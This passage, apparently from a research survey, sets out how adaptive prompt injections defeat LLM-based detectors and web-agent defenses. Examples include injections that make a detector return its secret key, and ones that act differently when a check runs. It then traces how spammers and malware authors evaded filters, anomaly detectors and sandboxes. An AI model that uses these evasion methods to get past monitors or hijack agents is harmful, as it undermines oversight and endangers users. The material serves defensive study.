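Such a check could catch an injection in perfect English, so it seems to avoid the weakness of perplexity filters. It depends on a different side effect, that an injection takes over any model that reads it.

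An attacker can remove that side effect too. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, point out that the key is in the same prompt as the untrusted text. An injection can therefore cause the detection model to return the key, even though the attacker doesn't know it, and still redirect the agent later. For such an attack,

$$\Pr(\text{missed}) = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2,$$

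where $\epsilon_1$ is the chance that the detection model ignores the injection and does its assigned task, and $\epsilon_2$ is the chance that it obeys the injection and returns the key. DataSentinel's training makes the model more likely to obey injections. This lowers $\epsilon_1$, which helps against ordinary attacks, but raises $\epsilon_2$.

Choudhary and colleagues wrote such an attack by hand. DataSentinel caught between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the seven kinds of injected task. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarization, probably because its developers had used summarization in training. After DataSentinel's training, the model was about 1% better at catching existing attacks than before, but up to 88% worse at catching the new one.

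Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel in another way, with attacks that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The model then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense. DataSentinel also transfers poorly to related problems it was not designed for. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), it caught 38.3% of attempts to make a system reveal its hidden instructions.

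MELON, the other secret-based defense in Nasr and colleagues' study, runs an agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions, which would suggest that an injection is directing them. With one open model as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The better attacks behaved differently in the two runs.

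Making an injection behave differently during a check is useful only if there is a check, so these injections are a clearer case of innovation than the workplace notes that passed the trained detectors. But that also means there is no reason to expect them to work better against an undefended agent.

### Retraining on the attacks that got through

The obvious response is to add the successful attacks to the detector's training data. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on agents that operate websites, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their attacks were pop-ups that looked like ordinary security checks, sign-in requests or permission requests. The button led to a malicious address that did not appear on the screen.

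Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across the defenses. Adaptation explains only part of this, because even before it the pop-ups succeeded 89% to 92% of the time against undefended agents, and most of the defenses barely reduced that. Several of the same defenses almost completely stopped older pop-ups that openly stated a malicious instruction.

SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, was an exception. It initially held the attacks' success rate to 16% with one type of agent and 24% with another. But nearly all its alarms came from a measure of visual complexity, because many of the attack pages had plain, uniform areas. Once the attacker could adjust the wording and background, the success rates rose to 81% and 78%. As with the borders of the handwritten digits, the detector had relied on a feature the attacker did not need.

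*WARD* (2026) describes a detector that kept the success rate of adaptive attacks low in a test where attacks on PromptGuard succeeded 92% of the time on average. But the larger version of WARD lowered the success rate of the original pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' test by at most about two percentage points, even before any adaptation.

Zhang and colleagues retrained that version on their attack pages, and it stopped all of the original attacks. To check for false alarms, they replaced the malicious pop-ups with harmless notices. Retraining had raised the false positive rate from 1.1% for both types of agent to 38.9% for agents that see only screenshots and 76.7% for agents that also read the page's code. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers report no new attacks designed for the retrained detector, so its perfect result covers only the original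 attacks.

Earlier work discussed in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) argues that a detector must raise very few false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 web pages contains an injection, and a detector catches every one but also flags 1.35% of harmless pages. Out of 100,000 pages, it would flag the 100 attacks and about 1,350 harmless pages. Few users would tolerate a detector when 93% of its alarms were false. The retrained version of WARD would be much worse on sites with many pop-ups.

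Retraining may work better with more varied examples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* argues that such training fails partly because its examples cover too few attack strategies. It also criticizes defenses that judge text without considering whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task.

### Weaker attackers and smaller budgets

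Most attackers lack a research team's resources and cannot make unlimited attempts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful as one part of a defense because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% to zero, but PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced it by only a few percentage points. Some detectors therefore do not reliably stop even a well-known attack.

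For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 real injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When they tested a sample unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts to revise each one, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models.

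They also trained a detector on these injections. Half of the test pages contained an injection, and the detector classified 98.3% of all test pages correctly from their HTML. But the unrevised injections rarely worked, so such a detector could block nearly all of them and still prevent few successful attacks.

This collection may make real attackers look weaker than they are. Chen and colleagues found their candidate pages with an existing detector and a list of suspicious phrases, so the collection would leave out injections that looked enough like ordinary text to escape both. If detectors have already pushed some attackers toward such text, the collection would be least likely to include those attackers' injections.

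Detectors can also do better when an attacker has few tries. In *CounterSteer* (2026), an adaptive attacker had six rounds to improve each injection. PIGuard cut the attacker's success rate from 67% to 17% with one model and from 73% to 36% with another, a much larger effect than in Nasr and colleagues' study. PromptGuard cut it only to 53% and 67%. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the number of tries may explain only part of the difference between them.

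Even the strongest models resist fewer attacks when the attacker has a larger budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) let an attacker adapt over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and the only one that held used ordinary software to check the model's replies.

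## How did spammers respond to filters that targeted their tricks?

No study of jailbreaks follows attackers on one service before and after it installs a filter. Spam has a much longer record. Bruce Guenter, a programmer, has collected the junk mail sent to trap addresses since 1998, and several research teams have searched this archive for signs that spammers reacted to filters. The traps collect spam whether or not a filter would have stopped it, so the archive isn't limited to successful attacks.

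### Filters that add up evidence

Early spam was easy to recognize. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) describes predictable subject lines about making money fast or refinancing a mortgage. Once email programs could block those subject lines, filters began searching message bodies for telltale words.

SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, relies on hundreds of rules that its developers write. Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelled drug name or an impossible date, and has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and treats the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold, usually 5.

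A Bayesian filter learns from examples instead, by counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. The most common version, naive Bayes, treats the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of a message as independent, so that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{message})} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

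Suppose spam and legitimate email are equally common, and a message contains a drug name that is 50 times as frequent in spam. That word adds $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ to the message's spam score. Three words that are each five times as frequent in legitimate email lower the score by about $1.6$ each, to about $-0.9$. The score is now below zero, so the message looks legitimate. A spammer can keep the sales pitch and offset it by adding innocent words, much as a long ordinary request can hide a gibberish suffix from a perplexity filter.

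Word filters blocked plain sales pitches, so spammers had a reason to write strangely, whereas perplexity filters give attackers a reason to write normally.

### Evasions that left new traces

Spammers began putting punctuation inside words like "viagra" or splitting them with meaningless HTML tags (formatting codes) that email programs did not display. People could still read the words, but a simple filter could not match them.

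Hardly any honest sender puts a meaningless tag in the middle of a word, so the trick was itself a sign of spam. Fawcett reports that some filters removed the tags before scanning the text and also counted them as evidence against the message.

Other spammers hid ordinary text in their emails. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), Betts, Biddle and colleagues examined 984 emails from Guenter's archive, sent between 2003 and 2018, and found hidden content in 370 (38%). They chose the sample to cover many kinds of email, so this percentage doesn't estimate how common the practice was. In 214 of the emails, spammers had hidden whole passages, some from books or web pages. In 186, they had hidden extra characters inside suspicious words. Only 23 had whole words hidden inside sentences, all sent in 2011 or earlier.

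A filter reading the code of an email with a hidden passage would find a lot of natural prose, but the recipient would see only the advertisement. Hiding the passage required unusual formatting. Of the 370 emails, 264 used text nearly the same color as its background and 218 used tiny fonts, often three pixels or smaller. Betts and colleagues point out that legitimate email would rarely use such small text, so a filter could look for it directly. A filter could also display each email, read the words off the picture and compare them with the words in the code, as Betts and colleagues did.

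Spammers also put the sales pitch in a picture, so text filters found nothing incriminating. Kaspersky, a security company, described graphical spam as the distinguishing feature of 2006. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers tried to confuse it by adding speckles and slanting the letters, which made their messages even less like ordinary correspondence than misspelled words had.

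It is unclear how common image spam was. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), found image attachments in less than 5% of each year's spam in Guenter's archive. But an email can also load a picture from a website. Betts and colleagues set aside 1.26 million emails from the same archive, 38% of those containing HTML, because these emails loaded content from elsewhere. Some of that content may have been logos or decoration instead of hidden sales pitches.

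Over about 15 years, spam went from plain text to broken words, hidden prose and pictures, and then largely back to plain text. According to Wang and colleagues, the share of spam containing HTML pages fell sharply after 2009, and by the first half of 2013 more than 80% of messages had a simple text format. The share containing links rose after 2011, possibly because spammers had found better ways to disguise web addresses.

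### Adding innocent words

Lowd and Meek tested ways to evade word filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to best separate spam from legitimate email.

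Lowd and Meek then calculated how many extra words a spammer would need to get half of the blocked spam through. The table shows the best result for each way of choosing words.

| Words added | Test messages sent to the filter | Needed for naive Bayes | Needed for maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Backfired | Backfired |
| Common English words | None | 898 | 845 |
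| Words common in English but rare in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,000–4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by testing | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to a message made it look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried this. Spammers who chose words more carefully did much better, especially if they could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Sending tens of thousands of tests is practical for someone who plans to send ten million emails.

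The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but nine added words were enough to make it fail half the time. Its accuracy came partly from giving some words very large weights, and an attacker who found those words could exploit them.

In Lowd and Meek's tests, the strongest attack cut the amount of spam that a naive Bayes filter blocked by 87%, and the amount that a maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test attacks used the same word lists as the training examples, and they did not search for new words that would fool the retrained filters.

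Retraining can also make a filter flag legitimate email, because spammers borrow words that other people use. In one experiment discussed in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), spam padded with common words made a filter more likely to flag legitimate messages. One proposed remedy was to ignore common words.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered whether a filter could detect the lists of unrelated words used to pad spam, since such lists are easy to spot. They thought that a spammer could get around this by copying web paragraphs that contained the right words, or by having a language model write sentences around them. Both methods would make the padding fluent so that a filter could not detect it as a word list. Spammers had little need for this at the time, since hiding paragraphs from books in their messages took almost no effort.

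### Six filters and 2.2 million messages

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 messages from Guenter's archive, dating from 1998 to 2010. This let them test both old and new filters on both old and new spam.

The new rules in each release matched less spam after the release date than before it, except for the newest release, which was too recent to judge. Most of the individual tricks the rules targeted also became rarer, but some persisted or became more common. The table gives examples, with the percentage of spam that used each one.

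| Trick or trace | Year of the release with the rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23 | 1 |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23 | 4 |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13 | 1 |
| Message with only an HTML version | 2003 | 28 | 18 |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1 | 5 |
| Sending computer's name contains its numerical address | 2007 | 2 | 9 |
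| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1 | 8 |

Many of the tricks that nearly vanished were easy to drop, since a spammer loses little by writing a subject line in lowercase or fixing a date. The fake identifiers were another disguise that left a detectable flaw, because spam software imitated Microsoft's email program but got the format wrong.

Five of the ten persistent features that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the one receiving the email. Several of these are typical of home internet connections. By then, spammers were sending much of their mail through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, many of them in people's homes. The growth of botnets would have made these features more common regardless of SpamAssassin's rules.

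More spam in foreign languages could also have raised the count of illegal characters, even if no spammer had adopted a trick. The rule looks for characters that the sender has not encoded properly, a common fault in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. In the part of the archive where Betts and colleagues checked the language, about a third of the emails were not in English, and Russian and Japanese were the most common other languages.

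Old and new kinds of spam circulated at the same time. In 2010, the newest filter release matched more rules than any other on 60% of messages, but older releases matched more on the rest. One large group of messages had almost entirely escaped the releases of 2002 to 2004, while the two newest releases caught more than 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of the spam in the archive in 2010, three years after a filter could first detect it. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old software or still believed in old methods. A developer who removes old rules to focus on the latest tricks may therefore let old spam through.

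In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb had earlier counted how many tricks survived. They tracked 495 SpamAssassin tests and classed 48% as extinct, meaning that the feature each test detects had nearly disappeared from spam by the end of the study period. Another 13% persisted, and the remaining 39% fluctuated or combined patterns. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages and classed 51% as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as mixed.

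The studies measured different things, so their similar extinction figures don't amount to a successful replication. Pu and Webb had not published their classification method, so Irwin and Friedman made their own. Irwin and Friedman also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which kept only about half of the earlier version's tests.

Their definition of extinction was loose. A feature counted as extinct if it was absent from the final month, unless its frequency had varied a great deal. They had an average of about 3,400 messages a month, so a feature that appeared in one of every 5,000 messages would be missing from the final month about half the time by chance. A feature could also count as extinct if it had never been common. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how many tricks spammers gave up because filters had started detecting them.

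### A rule that kept working

SpamAssassin's rules are public, so spammers could read them and change their messages before most users had installed the latest version. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason checked whether they did. He chose a rule that recognized an odd format in the marker separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of the spam in the developers' collection and no legitimate messages.

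The rule appeared in SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004 and in a full release that September. Its success rate stayed about level until the release, then declined slowly. In May 2005, a year after the rule became public, it was still catching a good portion of spam.

Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated software and couldn't get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with the filter at AOL, then a huge internet provider. He picked this rule to show that a successful rule could last, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a trick that is easy to change in principle can still survive for a long time, because the people sending the spam didn't write the software that produces it.

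### Did the filters cause the changes?

Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed when a filter had detected their tactics and abandoned those tactics. That probably happened, but their graphs would look similar if spammers had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for the tricks that are common at the time, so a rule written at a trick's peak will match less spam afterward, whatever the reason for the trick's decline.

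The sharpest drop in their data could be due to the closing of a single spam trap. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of that from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers quickly abandoned some peculiar tactics of 2006. Wang and colleagues, who used the same archive, report that one of Guenter's traps received a flood of mostly duplicate spam in 2006 and that he disabled it afterward. A few repeated campaigns could have dominated the 2006 figures, and closing the trap would have removed them from the data even if no spammer had changed anything.

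Broken-up HTML began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Calais Guerra and colleagues took SpamAssassin's rules as confirmation, but those rules can't explain the first months. Other filters may have caused the decline, since some were already counting bogus tags as evidence of spam by the end of 2003.

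Spam also changed for reasons unrelated to detection. Fawcett describes a surge in April 2003 of advertisements for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials, and a decline in one kind of money-transfer scam after police arrested the people running it. Irwin and Friedman's figures are also harder to interpret because 40% of their messages had already passed another system's checks on the sender.

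None of these studies could compare similar spammers who faced different filters, so they can't separate cause from coincidence. They do show that spammers often turned to an unnatural method when a word filter blocked a natural one. They provide much less evidence about the strength of the attacks, because they count features of messages, not how many recipients would have bought something without a filter.

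### What limited spam

Content filters still worked well despite spammers' many evasions. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested several free filters on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, when misspellings and bogus tags were at their height. The filters learned from corrections during the test. The results indicated that such filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate email, though one person's email may have been easier to learn than many people's combined.

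Other defenses were based on the sender rather than the wording. A spammer can forge most of the information at the top of an email, but not the internet address of the computer that connects to the recipient's server. Blocklists record addresses that have sent spam, and email providers use records like these to assign each sender a reputation.

Spammers could respond to address blocking too. *An update on spamming botnets* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) analyzed about 2 million spam messages and found that a small share of address ranges sent most of the spam, which made blocking look promising. But it also found that the hijacked computers were spreading widely across the internet. Finding new computers takes more work than changing spellings, but botnets let spammers do it on a large scale.

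Sender authentication makes it harder for spammers to escape a bad reputation. One standard, SPF, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email. Another, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. A third, DMARC, specifies how the receiving server should handle messages that fail. These standards don't determine whether a message is spam, and a spammer can authenticate a newly bought domain. But spammers can no longer easily forge a bank's address to exploit its reputation. They have to build a reputation of their own, keep buying domains or break into other people's accounts.

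The history of spam tricks can't show how much these measures contributed. Calais Guerra and colleagues had to switch off SpamAssassin's blocklist rules because they could not recover the blocklists' past contents.

Defenders could also intervene at the sale of the product. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software. Three banks handled the card payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

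Spammers could replace a web address or a hijacked computer quickly and cheaply, but getting a new bank to accept the seller's card payments could take days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues therefore argued that card companies and banks could hurt spammers more by refusing these payments than defenders could by removing websites. Their study did not test the effect of refusing payments.

A seller who wants card payments needs a bank however the email is worded, so better writing doesn't help evade this measure. The measure would not stop spam that aims to steal passwords or persuade an employee to wire money, because those schemes don't depend on card payments.

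### Spam written by language models

Spammers now have the tool that Lowd and Meek imagined. For *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze malicious and unwanted email from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated how often their detectors mistook human writing for a model's by testing the detectors on email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

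According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), language models were writing at least 51% of the spam in its data by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to request a payment. The model-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Some spam consisted of reworded copies of the same message, which suggests that senders were testing which version worked best.

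Hao told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. However, the researchers inferred this motive from the emails, and the same evidence also fits attackers using AI to save time or to make their emails more convincing with correct English. Filters may have encouraged spammers to use AI, but cheap language models would have appealed to them anyway.

The study also can't show that fluent spam gets through more often, because it used emails that Barracuda had already detected. If anything, the 51% shows that a commercial filter was catching a lot of model-written spam.

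Results are more worrying for existing phishing emails (messages that try to steal passwords or money by posing as someone trustworthy) that a model has rephrased. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint on original and rephrased emails, and found the rephrased ones harder to detect. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites other work in which filters that rely on fixed rules and features, such as keywords, were much worse at catching rephrased phishing emails.

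Other detectors did well on phishing written by language models. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that a model trained only on older phishing and harmless email achieved an F1 score of 0.91 on 333 personalized phishing emails written by a language model. The F1 score balances missed attacks against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) also found that its detector worked on model-written phishing after a text-cleaning step, but that test used only 88 emails. The researchers had generated about 300 and discarded the rest, many because the chatbots' safeguards had made them unconvincing.

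Rephrasing seems to defeat filters that learned the wording of old attacks, while detectors that rely on something closer to what an email asks the reader to do can still recognize a rewritten version. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* found that two large language models were good at spotting phishing without special training. The models struggled to tell spam from legitimate email, a distinction that often depends on whether the recipient wanted the message rather than on its text.

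All these tests may give inaccurate results for real campaigns. A single test email from a clean account lacks the bad reputation and the thousands of near-identical copies that help filters detect a real campaign. A test on text alone also omits those signals, so it can make a full email filter look weaker than it is.

Some researchers now look for signs that a model wrote the email. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts with 63 emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and studied whether writing style could identify them. A model's style is another artifact, and it is a particularly poor basis for blocking email because many honest people also use models to write theirs.

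Better prose may not make phishing more persuasive. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. When the phishing emails were generic, 3.9% of recipients clicked, with no real difference between emails written by a person and by a model. The rate rose to 10.0% when a model personalized each email using information from the web, and to 24.2% when people personalized the emails by hand.

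The model's advantage was its price of about $0.03 per email, which makes it practical to personalize messages to thousands of people. Spammers would want to do this even if there were no filters. Personalized emails also differ from one another, so a filter that looks for many copies of the same message would find fewer matches.

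## How did malware authors respond to detectors of unusual code?

Rewording malware to get past a filter is harder than rewording spam, because one wrong byte can stop a program from running. By 2009 researchers had nevertheless found ways to make attack code resemble ordinary network traffic and even English prose. The best field evidence from that period suggests that real attackers rarely used such disguises.

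### Signatures and code that changes its appearance

Many attacks of the 2000s used code injection. A program reserves limited memory for the data it receives, and a badly written program doesn't check that the data fits. An attacker who sends too much can overwrite neighboring memory and make the computer run part of the data as instructions. Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, did this to one computer after another.

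Early detectors relied on signatures, strings of bytes that appear in known attacks. A signature reliably catches exact copies. But somebody has to capture and study an attack before writing its signature, so the first victims have no protection, as Wang and Stolfo pointed out in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004).

Signatures also fail if every copy looks different. Polymorphic code encrypts its malicious part with a different key in each copy and carries a short decoder that restores the original when the code runs. *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009) traces the technique to a virus writer known as Dark Avenger. Other hackers later built similar tools for network attacks.

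The computer has to run the decoder first, so the attacker can't encrypt it, and a detector can look for decoders instead. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 decoders with each of six tools and found that several tools always left the same bytes in the same places. But the six tools had no such pattern in common, so a signature for one tool did not help against another, and one tool's decoders were almost as varied as random data.

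### Detectors that learn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything too different. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo designed at Columbia University, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values appears in the data that a server normally receives. It keeps separate profiles for different services and message lengths. For new data it computes

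$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{255}\frac{|x_i - \bar{y}_i|}{\sigma_i + \alpha},$$

where $x_i$ is the frequency of byte value $i$ in the new data, $\bar{y}_i$ is its average frequency in normal data, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that frequency. The constant $\alpha$ prevents division by zero. A byte value that is normally rare raises the score sharply if it suddenly becomes common.

PAYL resembles a perplexity filter but is cruder because it ignores byte order. Wang and Stolfo reported nearly 100% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.1% in one test on web traffic.

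Such a detector could easily spot polymorphic code, because web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while encryption produces many other byte values. Like the spammers who broke up words to defeat keyword filters, malware authors had evaded one kind of detector with a change that another kind could flag as abnormal.

Wang and Stolfo expected attackers to have trouble imitating normal traffic, because they would need to watch the target's traffic for a long time and then work out how to pad the attack to match it.

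Some hackers were trying to evade detectors that learn from data even before the PAYL paper appeared. Their tool CLET, described in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 2003, added bytes to an attack to bring its byte statistics closer to those of normal traffic. This padding is useful only against detectors that check such statistics, so CLET is fairly good evidence that detectors can cause innovation outside universities.

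### Matching the byte statistics

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) designed attacks to evade PAYL, roughly as Zhu and colleagues later did with perplexity filters. A blending attack is a polymorphic attack that imitates the statistics of normal traffic. The researchers assumed the attacker knew how PAYL worked and could observe some of the target's normal traffic.

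They trained PAYL on two weeks of web traffic to their university department, more than 4.3 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data). PAYL caught every attack they made with CLET, even at thresholds that flagged only 1 in 10,000 normal packets. Like perplexity filters, PAYL looked excellent when tested against existing attacks.

Fogla and colleagues encoded their own attack code to give it roughly normal byte frequencies, then padded it. They needed only 8 to 40 packets to learn a good enough profile of normal traffic, depending on packet length and how much detail PAYL checked.

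The main cost was extra length. If byte value $i$ has frequency $g_i$ in the encoded attack and $f_i$ in normal traffic, an exact match requires the attack to grow by a factor of at least

$$\delta = \max_i \frac{g_i}{f_i}.$$

If the most overused byte value makes up 6% of the attack but 2% of normal traffic, the attack must become three times as long, because padding can only dilute the excess by adding other bytes.

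Unusually long messages could also attract attention, so Fogla and colleagues divided the attack among several packets of ordinary size. The table shows how many packets they needed to evade PAYL, using the better of two encoding methods. One version of PAYL checked single bytes, and the other pairs of neighboring bytes.

| Normal packets flagged | 418-byte packets, single bytes | 418-byte packets, pairs | 1,460-byte packets, single bytes | 1,460-byte packets, pairs |
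|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter thresholds made the attack longer but didn't stop it. Even when PAYL flagged a tenth of normal packets, which would make it useless in practice, the attack needed only two or three large packets.

Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a one-for-one substitution of bytes that produces only normal byte pairs is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly. But the attacker only has to score below the threshold, and a fast approximate method was good enough for that. The version of PAYL that checked pairs gave higher scores to both the attacks and normal traffic, so it needed a higher threshold. It was only slightly better at detecting attacks overall, and in some of these tests it was easier to evade.

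The chosen vulnerability gave the attacker plenty of room for padding, because exploiting it required about 10,000 bytes of data in any case and the main attack code took up only 558. An attack with less space might have failed.

Song and colleagues, including Stolfo, who had helped design PAYL, later tried blending against Anagram, a detector that checks whether longer sequences of bytes have occurred in normal traffic. They succeeded with sequences of up to five bytes, but the attack and its padding no longer fit in one packet. They concluded that signatures and certain kinds of statistical detection are unlikely to remain practical.

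Fogla and colleagues acknowledged that some detectors might still catch blending attacks by checking whether the data contained working instructions. The packets had normal statistics, but they had to include a decoder that the computer could run.

### Attack code that resembles English

In *English Shellcode*, Mason, Small and colleagues (2009) tried to hide the decoder as well, which many researchers had assumed would always look different from harmless data. Injected code is usually called shellcode because it often opens a command shell, a program that lets the attacker control the computer. Ordinary letters and punctuation marks have the same byte values as some machine instructions, so the same bytes can be both text and a program.

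The system wrote text from left to right with a language model trained on about 15,000 Wikipedia articles and 27,000 books. It tested whether each candidate passage also worked as code and prioritized working code over good English. Fourteen years later, Zhu and colleagues combined a language model with an attack goal in a similar way to produce readable suffixes.

An early version took an average of 12 hours to produce a decoder. A faster version routinely produced a complete result in less than an hour on an ordinary computer. The text had the rhythm of English but made little sense. It was also long, and code that only ended a program became 2,054 bytes of prose.

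Mason and colleagues accepted that their text was distinguishable from real English, but doubted that a detector could reliably tell the difference while keeping up with a network's traffic. Their evidence was limited. They interpreted 500 Wikipedia articles and six of their samples as code, compared the results by eye, and found a similar mix of instruction types in both. They did not test the samples against a working detector such as PAYL.

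Mason and colleagues had a strong argument about the recognizable traces that existing disguise tools left behind. They agreed with earlier work by Song's group that these traces were "not intrinsically symptomatic of polymorphic code". English shellcode proved this, since it was polymorphic code without the strange bytes. However it was worded, it still had to decode itself and run.

### Did real attackers use these methods?

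Song and colleagues state in their abstract that encryption-based disguise and blending are both "currently being used in the wild". They don't report how often, and later in the paper they say they expect attackers to adopt blending based on machine learning soon. They may have had CLET's padding in mind. Mason and colleagues write that most observed attacks had used relatively naive tools.

The field evidence supports Mason and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Real-world Polymorphic Code Injection Attacks* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2009) examined more than 1.2 million attacks recorded against real computers in European research and education networks between March 2007 and October 2008, and found only 41 different decoders. Most were variations of simple, widely used decoders, and none seemed to come from an advanced disguise tool, although several such tools were freely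 available.

Vulnerable programs often reject input that contains certain byte values, and encoding the attack is a convenient way to avoid those values, so much of the encryption may not have been an attempt at disguise. The researchers suggest that attackers were satisfied with how well crude methods worked, and that many copied code from existing malware.

The number of attacks overstates the number of attackers, because about two-thirds of the attacks came from 143 infected computers that repeatedly tried to infect others. The detector ran incoming data in a simulated processor and looked for code that decrypted itself. Because it did not depend on byte statistics, it could have caught a blending attack with an ordinary decoder. But systems of this kind miss plain attack code and metamorphic code, which an attacker rewrites instead of encrypting, as the same three researchers explain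 in *Comprehensive Shellcode Detection using Runtime Heuristics* (2010). The recording ended a year before Mason and colleagues published their method, so we can't tell from it whether anyone later used English shellcode.

Attackers probably had little need to make their traffic look normal. PAYL achieved its best reported result at a false positive rate of 0.1%. According to Song and colleagues, even that rate could produce hundreds of alerts per second on a fast network, which would make a detector unusable. If few networks could practically block traffic based on byte statistics, most attackers could have ignored those statistics without losing anything.

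### Malware that checks whether anyone is watching

Malware also arrives in files that people download. Encryption and compression can hide the contents of these files from scanners, so defenders began to run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what a program does. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Malware authors responded with programs that look for signs of observation and hide their malicious behavior if they find any.

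*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) looked for 53 of these tricks in 183,340 Windows programs. Its trend analysis used 20,000 malicious programs per year from 2016 to 2020. Of those that ran, 32% used at least one trick in 2016, 30% in 2018 and 40% in 2020. The figure for harmless programs was 8%.

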